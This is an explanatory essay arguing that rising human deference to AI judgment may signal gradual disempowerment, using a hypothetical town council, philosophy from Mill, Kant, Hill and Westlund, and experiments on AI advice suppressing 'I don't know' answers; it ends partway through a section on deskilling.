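# Rising deference to AI judgment as a sign of human disempowerment

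## What is the claim about deference to AI, and what does it rest on?

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its judgment in place of one's own because the system gave it. People have long deferred to doctors, lawyers and other advisers, mostly to their benefit, and now they also defer to chatbots. Some researchers fear that people will gradually lose influence over society as AI takes over work, culture and decisions, and rising deference is one proposed sign of that loss. Besides following bad advice, people who stop checking AI output and come to think less of human judgment may lose the ability to object to later changes.

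In a hypothetical example of this pattern, a town council that decides a few dozen planning applications a month buys an AI system to summarise each file and recommend approval or refusal. In the first year, members read the recommendation alongside their planning officer's report, argue about it and overrule it fairly often. The recommendations turn out well, and fewer applicants appeal. By the third year, members have stopped opening the files because, as far as anyone can tell, the summaries have never been badly wrong. The planning officer has retired and not been replaced. In the sixth year, a councillor wants to refuse a warehouse that the system recommends, because it would ruin a popular footpath. Her colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask what qualifies her to overrule the system. The council's solicitor warns that doing so would look reckless if the developer sued, and she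 withdraws the motion.

The council kept its legal powers throughout, each step was sensible at the time, and its planning decisions may well have improved. But if the recommendations began to go wrong in the seventh year, it is hard to see who would notice or dare to say so.

### Gradual disempowerment

The wider theory behind the worry is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these three systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, but mainly because the systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend, while states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, the pressure to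 keep people reasonably content weakens, even if every AI system does just what its owner asks.

The part of this theory closest to deference is its account of culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices, values and art as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant needed human minds to carry it. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread because they helped the people who held them, and creeds that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Many harmful ideas spread anyway, but this dependence on people limited how far a culture could drift from their interests. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still did the thinking and passed the ideas on. AI could take over both roles, since it can write a story, choose who sees it and discuss it with them afterwards. Ideas might then spread because they suit AI systems,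 whether or not they benefit people. A low opinion of human judgment could be one such idea, though that example is not in the paper.

The paper does describe something close to the council. Politicians might keep the formal power to decide while turning to AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them "and what the law even is". In its more extreme scenario, states come to treat human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that once machines do better, people will regard it as irresponsible to involve humans in important decisions. He said that putting a human surgeon in charge will look like letting a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Duvenaud does not think politicians who rely on AI are necessarily a problem in the short run, since good politicians already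 rely on human advisers and voters may feel better represented.

### Deference, trust, reliance and delegation

People use several words for leaning on a machine as if they were interchangeable, and this causes trouble once anyone tries to measure something.

- **Trust** is an attitude: the belief that an adviser is good enough to depend on. Researchers usually measure it by survey.
- **Reliance** is a behaviour: acting on an adviser's output, whatever one says about trusting it.
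- **Delegation** is handing over a task or decision, with or without keeping the means to take it back.
- **Deference** is adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because of who or what gave it. The usual motive, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), is that people perceive the other party as more capable than themselves.

Suppose a council's AI system recommends approving a house on a flood plain. One councillor tells pollsters she distrusts AI, but votes for the recommendation because she has thirty more files to get through. She relies on the system without trusting it. The chair thinks the system is excellent, but doesn't rely on it because he habitually reads the flood maps himself and votes on what he finds. A third councillor defers to the system. He believed the site would flood, but the recommendation alone convinces him that it won't. The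 council also delegates applications for garden sheds to the system, letting it decide them without councillors considering each one, and votes every year on whether to continue.

A survey on trust would count the chair but not the councillor who was in a hurry. The voting record would show that the newer member voted in line with the recommendation, but not whether he had checked the maps and reached the same conclusion himself.

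Deference in this strict sense means replacing one's own reasons with the AI's output. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), a philosophical paper, contrasts this with adding the output to one's own reasons as a further, perhaps very weighty, consideration. If the newer member had weighed the recommendation against the floods he remembers, he might still have voted yes, but he would have kept his own reasons for objecting to a later one.

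Delegation has a similar dividing line. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares it with electing representatives, where citizens hand over lawmaking but still govern themselves as long as they can understand, criticise and replace the people they elected. The shed arrangement passes that test on paper, but it passes in practice only if someone at the council can still tell a good decision about a shed from a bad one.

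### The three shifts

The claim about disempowerment concerns three changes in how people act and what they value.

- **People accept AI decisions.** An AI system's output settles questions that a person would once have settled. Specialists already recognise the broad risk: *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes a category for the loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled".
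- **People decline to check AI output.** Sometimes they skip the check altogether, and sometimes they substitute a weak one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a mark of accuracy, and in which experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan described.
- **People value human judgment less.** This is a change in values about agency, meaning views on how much people should judge, check and decide for themselves. An online joke about teenagers who ask the chatbot Claude what to do at every turn gives a small taste of it. Hundreds of people took up the role in earnest, according to Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, which adds that serious thinkers defend far more extensive deference on philosophical grounds.

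The shifts can happen separately. The council accepted recommendations for two years before it stopped reading files, and it stopped reading files well before anyone thought it wrong to overrule the system. The change in values probably does the most to make the other two last, because it is much harder for residents to shame a council into reading the files again if its members consider that vain than if they are just lazy.

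### The argument in five steps

The argument from these shifts to disempowerment runs as follows.

1. The three shifts are happening.
2. Exposure to AI helps to cause them.
3. They weaken people's capacity to contest later changes.
4. Ordinary changes of values do not do this, or do it much less.
5. So the shifts are a distinctive sign of disempowerment.

The capacity to contest is the ability of individuals, groups and institutions to notice a change, assess it, object to it and have it reversed. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists what an institution needs for a well-founded challenge to change its practice: a way to record the evidence, access to someone with authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to act on it. A hospital committee may have the authority to suspend an AI system but no safe way to run the ward without it. Another hospital could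 switch systems easily, but nobody there has a duty to hear the complaint. Neither hospital can correct its practice, and better critical thinking among the staff would not fix either problem.

Each premise calls for a different kind of evidence. To establish that the shifts are happening, researchers need to repeat the same measure over time. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that under 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them, which is low but doesn't show whether checking is declining. The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that a team reverses, is a promising behavioural measure but hard to interpret. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports a pooled rate near 90% in studies of clinical decision-support software, with a range from 49% to 96%. That figure mostly reflects clinicians dismissing pop-up alerts, so it is not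 good evidence of independent judgment. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because people should overrule a system less often as it improves.

Supporting the causal premise requires experiments that assign some people to use AI and others not to, or studies that follow the same people for years. Without such evidence, the causation could run the other way. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that people chose AI guidance more often when they trusted the available humans less, a pattern called deferred trust. If this mostly explains the shifts, people turn to AI because they already have a low opinion of human judgment. The shifts would still be real, but limiting exposure to AI would do little about them.

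The premise about weakened contestation is the hardest to test. The most direct evidence would come from cases where something went wrong, and would show whether people noticed, whether they objected, and whether anyone with authority changed course. Research on individual skills covers part of this. Computer Weekly's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions that reliance on AI tools can weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. Those effects would make a bad change harder to notice and assess, but they don't show whether a town could still get it reversed, since a few alert people with a working complaints procedure might be enough.

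The comparison with ordinary value change rests partly on philosophy, with precedents in John Stuart Mill and others, and partly on history. Suppose the town comes to care less about footpaths and more about warehouses. People who love footpaths can still campaign, and they may eventually win. But if the town comes to believe that residents have no business judging planning, the campaigners have no one left to persuade. This contrast is intuitive, but the problem may not be specific to AI, since deference to a priesthood or a ruling party has also made later changes hard to contest. If those cases work the same way, the danger lies in deference generally, and AI matters because it could spread deference so widely and quickly.

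Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs careful wording. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) state that deference is not in itself a sign of disempowerment as they define it. Children rightly defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give up authority. Their concept, situational disempowerment, applies to people who hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. It concerns how things turn out for a person, whereas the capacity to contest concerns what people could do. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a development that would clear a forest. If the draft misstates the person's view, the person is disempowered in that situation but can still write a better comment. The council could be in the opposite position, with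 accurate beliefs and votes that match its values, but no way to tell if that changed.

So the fifth step supports only the claim that rising deference is a sign of disempowerment, as a fever is a sign of infection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that individually reasonable decisions can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, but that dependence need not end in disempowerment. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. A council that could hire a new planning officer next month still has such a means.

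### Who makes this argument

Kulveit and colleagues supply the wider theory of gradual disempowerment but don't argue that rising deference to AI judgment is a sign of it. They come close when they warn that gradual disempowerment may subvert the usual mechanisms of course-correction, and when they include cultural norms that support human agency among the possible remedies. But the indicators they propose include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that humans create and the complexity of legislation. None directly measures how readily people adopt AI judgments or how often they check them.

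The closest statement of this claim is in *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), which argues that cultural disempowerment is by its nature hard for people to notice. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting. But culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so a drift away from human interests may feel like a change in what they want. This claim is about culture as a whole, and if people can be content while this happens, asking them whether they are content cannot test it. Deference is easier to study because a researcher can count how many files the councillors opened, even if they feel no loss.

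*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) also argues that institutions lose the capacity to contest. In its account, this happens because governments keep moving resources to whatever is most prominent at the moment, even if no one defers to anything. None of these works combines the three shifts and the contrast with ordinary value change to draw the conclusion in step five. The argument is best read as an extension of Kulveit and colleagues' theory, though either can fail while the other succeeds.

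That independence matters for at least one objection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, accepts that power may concentrate among capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little reason to think that all humans would lose power unless the AI systems were misaligned, that is, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies might stay firmly in control. This objection seriously weakens the claim that humanity as a whole faces disempowerment. It weakens the argument about deference much less, because a public that no longer checks AI output is poorly placed to contest what those few dozen people do with it. One participant in the expert survey imagined this outcome, with people handing so many decisions to tools from two AI companies that their ability to think critically degrades and the companies'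 owners gain influence.

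## Why would a change in values about human agency differ from other changes of values?

Within a few generations, many people have changed their minds about eating meat, who may marry and how heavily to tax the rich, and hardly anyone thinks these changes disempowered humanity. Anyone defending the fourth premise of the argument has to explain why a falling regard for human judgment is different.

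### Settling questions and reopening them

Views on how much people should judge and decide for themselves affect how questions are reopened on nearly every subject, from diet to taxation. They govern who may raise a question again, whether a layperson's doubts deserve a hearing, and whether checking is considered conscientious or fussy. Most other values settle a particular question, at least for the person who holds them. For example, someone who believes that killing animals for food is wrong has already decided against eating meat.

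*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction and calls for a science of how AI alters preferences. It describes meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's own preferences should be, such as a wish to be rid of a racist instinct, and preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences come about. Suppose a man would be glad to turn vegetarian after reading about farming, but would resent turning vegetarian because a recipe app had quietly hidden the meat dishes. His diet would be the same either way. If he stops caring how he came by his tastes, he loses his reason to object to the app and to anything else that influences him in the same way.

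Values about human agency can't be sharply separated from other values. Taxation is usually just one of the questions people settle, but a tax on newspapers makes other questions harder to reopen. The belief that a marriage can never end is a view about marriage that also stops couples from reconsidering their own. It is therefore better to ask how much a change in any given value would affect people's ability to revisit their other values. A change in values about diet would have almost no effect, but a change in people's willingness to overrule an adviser they consult about everything could have a large one.

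### An illustration with numbers

The numbers here are made up and serve only to show the structure. Suppose the weight that a society gives to some value lies between 0 and 1, and outside influence pushes it in one direction by 0.05 a year. The influence might be advertising, or the way an AI system habitually frames the subject. People notice some of the pushes, object and undo them. Call the share that they reverse c. What remains each year is 0.05 × (1 − c), so over ten years the value drifts by

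10 × 0.05 × (1 − c) = 0.5 × (1 − c).

With c = 0.8, the ten-year drift is 0.1. With c = 0.2, it is 0.4.

When people change their minds about meat, only one value changes, whereas a fall in c increases the drift of every value under pressure. If twenty values are under equal pressure, a fall in c from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.3 to the drift of each, even if the pressures are unrelated.

People's regard for their own judgment helps to keep c high, but something may be pushing on that value too. Suppose that c faces a downward push of 0.05 a year and that people reverse a share c of that push. Starting from 0.8, c loses 0.01 in the first year and takes 33 years to reach zero. Starting from 0.2, it loses 0.04 in the first year and reaches zero in the fifth year. A town's fondness for footpaths doesn't help people reverse pushes against it, so it doesn't become easier to erode as it shrinks.

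The example relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the pushes keep the same direction. If they varied at random, they would partly cancel, and a low c would matter less. The second is that every reversal is good, which is false. A society that reversed 80% of the pressure against slavery would have kept slavery for longer. People should want c to be high for bad pushes and low for good ones, which requires being able to tell them apart. The example shows that if deference to AI lowers c, the effect spreads in a way that the effect of a change in diet does not. It doesn't show that deference does lower c, which depends on what happens to people's skills, habits and institutions. It also doesn't show that drift is bad or that people should resist all of it.

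### Mill, Kant and Popper on giving up the power to decide

John Stuart Mill considered this kind of choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He defends people's right to make bad choices about their own lives, but argues that a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery should be void, because freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". We usually leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all later use of it. His choice therefore defeats the purpose that would have justified respecting it.

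Mill objects to the slavery contract because it takes away the chooser's power to choose again, which is very close to premise 4's claim about deference. His objection doesn't depend on how dreadful slavery is, since he would let people ruin themselves with drink. Mill thought the reasoning applied much more widely, though he didn't follow it very far. He conceded that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but he held that outside money matters there is hardly any agreement from which people should have no liberty at all to withdraw.

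Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) describes people who give up their judgment without any contract. Like minors, they cannot use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. Kant thinks adults stay in this condition out of laziness and cowardice, because it is comfortable. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician for their diet. Their guardians warn them that thinking for themselves is dangerous. In time they grow fond of the arrangement and really can't do without it, because they have never practised using their own judgment. The change in what they value and the loss of ability reinforce each other.

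Kant's version also concerns people who had no part in the choice. He imagines a council of clergy binding itself by oath to an unalterable doctrine, to keep a permanent guardianship over its members and, through them, over the people. He argues that such a pact is "null and void", even if parliaments and the sovereign confirm it, because one age has no right to stop later ages from correcting its mistakes. But he allows a person to put off his own enlightenment for a while, and a people to live under a provisional order as long as every citizen stays free to publish criticism of it.

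Karl Popper raised the political version of the puzzle in a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012) recounts the footnote, which considers that a majority might decide that a tyrant should rule. Popper credited the idea to the philosopher Leonard Nelson and discussed it alongside two better-known paradoxes, that total freedom lets the strong suppress the weak and that unlimited tolerance destroys tolerance. If a decision is right because the majority made it, then the vote for the tyrant is right, even though no later vote will count.

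According to Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats*, Popper defined democracy as a means of removing those in power without bloodshed, which avoids the question of whether "the people" ever really rule. On that definition, a majority that installs a tyrant is ending democracy rather than exercising it, because it gives up the power to remove its rulers peacefully. By analogy, whether people could dismiss an AI adviser matters more than how often they follow it.

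These precedents support the general idea, but the contract, the oath and the vote are each a single act that a court or a constitution could in principle refuse to recognise. Deference to AI involves no such act, since nobody signs anything when a council stops opening its files. A closer precedent would be someone who willingly gives up her own judgment day by day, leaving nothing for a court to strike down.

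### The deferential wife

*Servility and Self-Respect* (Thomas Hill, 1973) gives the example of a Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and rather proud of her deference. Hill felt that something was morally wrong here, but he saw that if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have any right to complain.

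Hill's answer was that she fails to appreciate her standing as an equal. In his later essay *Self-respect reconsidered*, he says this failure can come from not knowing that one has equal rights or from valuing them too little. In *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, Stark (1997) summarises his position as the view that someone who doesn't properly value her own moral rights violates a duty to herself. That would explain how servility can be a fault even when it harms no one else.

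The diagnosis only partly applies to AI. The wife is wrong about her standing, because her husband has no higher moral rank than she does. But an AI system may well know more about medicine than its user, in which case a user who thinks so is correct. People can doubt their own judgment without doubting their right to judge. Hill's worry starts to apply when they go from thinking "it knows more than I do" to thinking "it isn't my place to decide", as the town council did over the warehouse.

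Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* gives another reason to handle the comparison with care, because it distinguishes deference to a person's will from deference to their judgment. The wife defers to her husband's will: she treats the bare fact that he wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A patient normally defers to a doctor's judgment. Garnett imagines a patient who learns from an email open on the doctor's screen that she bears him a grudge. She has prescribed one medicine to harm him, although she believes another would suit his condition. A patient who still trusts her expertise takes the other one, following her judgment and ignoring what she wants. Most deference to AI is deference to judgment, and Garnett argues only that deference to another's will always diminishes autonomy. He allows that deference to judgment sometimes does so too, but leaves open when. The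 distinction is harder to apply if the company behind an AI system has shaped the system's recommendations to serve its own interests, because a user who means to follow a judgment may then be following the company's will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a disagreement about whether the wife governs herself at all. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly, as the wife does with hers. Susan Babbitt replies that servility has become so habitual in the wife that she lacks the kind of self that could be autonomous.

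Andrea Westlund's answer avoids both positions and is more useful for premise 4. She argues that a person governs herself if she holds herself answerable to "external critical perspectives" (quoted from her original paper in Jackson 2018, *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*). *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund 2011) explains that this takes more than being clever or articulate. A deeply deferential woman may be able to weigh objections and construct arguments, but she has no sense that she owes an answer. When someone challenges the way she lives, she hears the challenge as addressed through her to somebody else. If she does feel she owes an answer, Westlund counts her as autonomous, however little weight she gives to her own wishes.

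Two women might each let an AI system manage their savings, with identical results. A friend asks each of them why she holds so many bonds. The first says that the system's forecasts have been more accurate than her own guesses for four years, that she would reconsider if that changed, and that she hadn't thought about inflation. The second tells the friend to ask the system. Counting how often each woman follows the system's advice would not distinguish them, but only the first is answerable in Westlund's sense.

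Westlund asks only that a person be open to finding that she can't defend a commitment, and describes this as a kind of humility. The person doesn't need to win an argument with a friend who challenges her. Westlund accepts that most people have some values that nobody has ever challenged. Those values can still be their own, because what matters is how they would respond to a challenge.

Hill and Westlund would therefore disagree about when deference to AI goes wrong. Hill would object as soon as people undervalue their own standing, Westlund only once they no longer feel that they must answer for what they do. Westlund's threshold fits premise 4 better, because critics can still argue with people who defer heavily but remain answerable, and can sometimes persuade them. A society of such people keeps part of its capacity to contest.

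It keeps only part, however. *Answerability*, a chapter that replies to Westlund, argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, because autonomy also depends on a person's external circumstances. A councillor could be ready to defend or abandon her vote on the warehouse and still have no planning officer to tell her whether the system's traffic estimate is any good.

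### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Westlund's account concerns how people hold their values, while Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts on AI alignment, focuses more on how people acquire them. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that AI systems can increasingly affect how they change, and that these systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produced it. Asking whether the new values are better is little help, because the answer depends on whether they are judged by the old values or the new ones.

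Ammann gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley comes to love it because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting videos about it. Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between. The cases differ in how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

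Daniel could acquire the habit of letting an AI system decide as legitimately as he acquired his taste for jazz. He could try it, compare the results with his own choices and carry on. But if an algorithm later starts to influence his politics, the habit makes him less likely to notice, and less inclined to trust himself if he does. A legitimate change in his values about agency has then made it harder for later changes to be legitimate, which loving jazz would not have done. This argument goes beyond what Ammann claims, but it may be the best way to put premise 4, because the first change need not involve manipulation or a mistake.

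Sometimes people's values change without anyone pressing them to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses adaptive preferences, which the philosopher Jon Elster explained through the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. People who can no longer follow an AI system's reasoning might likewise come to believe, sincerely, that following it was never important, and they would report no loss.

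The ability to change course can't be an absolute requirement, though. One of Ammann's readers gave the example of a hanging bridge on which stopping halfway is dangerous, so a person might sensibly commit to crossing without the option of turning back. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive and accepts that the test has a drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone against war, unless the process somehow gave all of them a proper chance to back out. Anyone who uses this test to object to deference has to accept that it will also rule out some good changes.

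### Churches, parties and free speech

None of these precedents involves a machine. Kant's main example is a church, and Mill describes the individual Jesuit as the slave of his order. He also warns that state control of education creates "a despotism over the mind". If obedience to a church or political party and a falling regard for free speech or education also make later changes harder to contest, then rising deference to AI looks like a new case of an old problem and hardly a distinctive sign of disempowerment.

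The objection does show that values about human agency are not unique. Premise 4 can still hold, because it compares deference with ordinary changes of value. Regard for free speech is not ordinary in the relevant sense, since it is one of the values that govern reopening. But by the same reasoning, people who worry about AI should be as alarmed by falling support for a free press as by councillors who don't open their files.

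Still, obedience as such doesn't belong in this group, and Kant explains why. An army officer must carry out his orders, but he should be free to publish criticisms of how the army is run. A citizen must pay a tax but may argue in print that it is unjust, and a pastor who preaches his church's doctrine may also write about its errors. People who obey while continuing to argue leave the question open. A party that demands only loyal votes therefore does less damage than one that demands belief. Deference replaces a person's own judgment, so it is closer to belief than to obedience, even when nobody demands it.

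Deference also does a different kind of damage from censorship. A journalist silenced by the government knows what she would have written, and she may write it when the government falls. Someone who has stopped forming views has nothing to publish, so a law protecting free speech does little for her. But if speech is free, a few people who still form their own views can reach everyone else. Kant thought a free public would almost inevitably become enlightened, because some independent thinkers always turn up, even among its guardians. The history of churches and political parties partly supports his view, since many had a strong hold over their members' judgment and later lost it. This is a reason to be cautious about treating deference as irreversible.

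If AI is a special case, the most likely reason is that it influences so many parts of a person's life. A political party mainly tells its members what to think about politics, whereas the same chatbot may advise one person about her diet, her marriage, her taxes and whether she relies too much on chatbots. In the drift example, that means a lower c for many values at once. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) similarly argues that AI systems that frame people's choices on a large scale could inhibit the decentralised learning that human truth-seeking depends on, and leave people with a kind of "autocomplete for life".

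But the medieval church's influence was broad too. It ran schools, and its courts ruled on marriages and wills. AI advice also may not be uniform, since people who use rival systems may get different answers and have to choose between them. Koralus also argues that people who refuse AI may become unable to act effectively as their choices grow more complicated. For example, someone who needs an AI summary to understand a 400-page planning file would struggle to contest the plan without one. Breadth is a plausible reason to give AI special attention, but it depends on how companies build these systems and how people use them.

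### Can people take it back?

Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery doesn't seem to apply to someone who asks a chatbot what to cook or how to vote. The slave gives up all his freedom permanently, whereas she defers on only some decisions and can stop whenever she likes. Kant also allowed people to postpone their enlightenment for a limited time.

Mill's exception is also narrow. He wants the law not to enforce the contract, but nothing in the passage would stop a man from serving a master for forty years, provided he could leave on any day. So Mill offers no case for forbidding people to defer to AI, and this part of his chapter gives little reason even for alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* tests whether people still have a realistic way to regain influence, so it is also lenient towards delegation that a society can undo.

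The best reply comes later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill discusses bureaucracy. He imagines a government that runs the railways, banks, universities and charities, and recruits the ablest people to do it. Nobody has signed away any freedom, the press is free, and the people elect the legislature. Yet the public has become "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience, to criticise or check" what the officials do. Even a revolution wouldn't help, because nobody else could do the officials' jobs and the new ruler would have to keep them. Mill adds that the better the administration works, the worse the evil becomes. This is partly why he wants ordinary people to get practice by serving on juries and running local affairs, even where officials would do the job better.

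People can keep a right to withdraw after they have lost the ability to use it, or the wish to. In the philosophical example of the Deferential Wife, usually nobody coerces her, so she could leave at any time. She stays because she sees no reason to leave and doesn't think her own interests would count as one. If the worry about AI is that people will stop wanting to decide for themselves, being free to start again whenever they want does little to address it.

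This reply shows what could happen, but how far it applies is an empirical question. The bureaucracy Mill described was dangerous because it absorbed nearly all the talent in the country. When people consult a chatbot, their town still has its doctors, although it may stop training new ones. Mill also thought that only criticism from equally able people outside the bureaucracy could keep it competent. A rival AI system might provide such criticism at very little cost, so people who lack the skill to check an adviser themselves may still be able to get a second opinion. It is less clear whether that restores their own ability to contest advice, since they may be unable to tell which system is right.

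The drift example shows roughly how much it matters that deference is partial and temporary. Suppose that outside influence is pushing ten values, and that c falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for only three of them. The average drift over ten years is then 0.19, compared with 0.1 if people defer on nothing and 0.4 if they defer on everything. Or suppose that c falls for all ten values, but people restore it to 0.8 after five years. The ten-year drift is then 0.25, of which 0.2 built up in the first five years. Restoring c doesn't reverse that earlier drift, because in this example c covers only new pushes. Partial, temporary deference does much less harm than Mill's slavery contract, but even people who can withdraw from it keep the drift that has already built up unless someone reopens the old pushes.

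### What survives of the premise

Premise 4 is defensible as a claim about degree. Changes in values about agency affect how people revisit their other values much more than most changes in diet, marriage customs or tax policy do. The size of the difference depends on how many subjects people defer about, whether they still feel answerable for the result, and whether they have kept a workable alternative. A woman who follows an AI system's medical advice, but would explain her decision to anyone who asked and could see a doctor next week, has changed her values in a way that threatens very little. The council defers about only one subject, but it is in a worse position than she is because it has lost its planning officer and its councillors no longer think that overruling the system is their job.

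So "distinctive", in the argument's conclusion, can mean only that rising deference differs from ordinary changes of value, not that AI alone produces such a shift. Rising deference is also limited as a sign of disempowerment, because people who have come to value their own judgment less may still be in charge of their lives. Garnett points out that if someone believes today that he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow, he may not govern himself for long, but that is no reason to doubt that he governs himself now. The premise supports a prediction about how well people who value their own judgment less will cope with the next change, and researchers can check that prediction only by watching what people do when that change comes.

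## How could deference weaken people's capacity to contest later changes?

To contest a change, someone has to notice it, be able to assess it, be willing to object, and have a route by which the objection counts. The councillor who wanted to refuse the warehouse lacked only the willingness. She could see the harm and had a vote, but she gave up because objecting looked reckless. Premise 3 holds if deference to AI weakens some of these four conditions and nothing else makes up for the loss.

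### Small losses multiply

Suppose each of the four parts works nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that all four work is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If each works only seven times out of ten, the chance drops to about 0.24. These numbers are invented, but they show how a society could lose most of its ability to reverse bad changes without any single part failing dramatically.

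Independence is a strong assumption. If the parts always fail on the same occasions, four parts at 0.7 still give 0.7 overall. If they tend to fail on different occasions, the result can be as low as zero.

A group's capacity to contest a decision also depends on whether its members tend to fail together. If ten residents each have an independent 24% chance of getting a bad decision reversed, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. But residents usually share one council and one appeals process. If that process has a 70% chance of working, and works or fails for everyone at once, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to about 69%, even if each resident's own chance is still 24%. Adding more residents barely helps. Residents could also all miss the same problem if they consult the same AI system and it fails to notice it. Nearly all the available experiments test individuals,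 so they may overstate the danger where a few people still check and understate it where everyone fails in the same way.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People usually check a claim because they doubt it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice removes that doubt. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that a chatbot trained mostly on text would get wrong, and the chatbot they used nearly always gave wrong answers. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the chatbot. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%.

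People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. When no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. This fits earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident.

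Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI consulted it less and declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment but not their capacity to do so. In a final experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as AI summaries do in search results, and participants with no money at stake declined to answer just 1% of the time.

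These effects are large, but the researchers rigged the questions, and participants had no particular reason to expect that. Chatbots are often right about films outside the laboratory, so some of this behaviour is a sensible habit applied in an unusual setting. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. It is also an inference that an effect found with film trivia would extend to noticing changes in society, though a plausible one, since a person who no longer registers her own ignorance has lost the usual prompt to look further.

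A slant in what an adviser treats as a good outcome is harder to catch than a factual error, because no single answer is false. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that chatbots carry values from their training and their developers' choices, and that users who take the output as neutral information adopt those values without knowing it. Suppose forty towns use planning systems that all give slightly more weight to jobs than to open space. Each recommendation looks reasonable, and no councillor can point to a neighbouring town that does things differently.

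Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw on studies that measured political and cultural leanings in widely used models, and on trials in which models shifted people's stated positions at least as well as humans did. But they concede that most research on delegation records intentions or self-reported use, and very little of it observes people adopting AI advice in decisions that matter. They also think convergence is avoidable, and that whether it happens depends on how many companies supply the advice, how similar their systems' answers are and how far each system adapts to its user.

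A theoretical result also supports having a variety of AI systems. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that pool what people believe and feed the result back to them. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people learn less well about at least one of the things they are trying to find out. In the planning example, the other thirty-nine towns could compare themselves with a town that used a different system.

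### Being able to assess it

Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out whether it is wrong, and that often takes a skill she will keep only if she uses it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how people can gradually lose such a skill by repeatedly delegating it, even when each decision to delegate is reasonable. Researchers call this deskilling.

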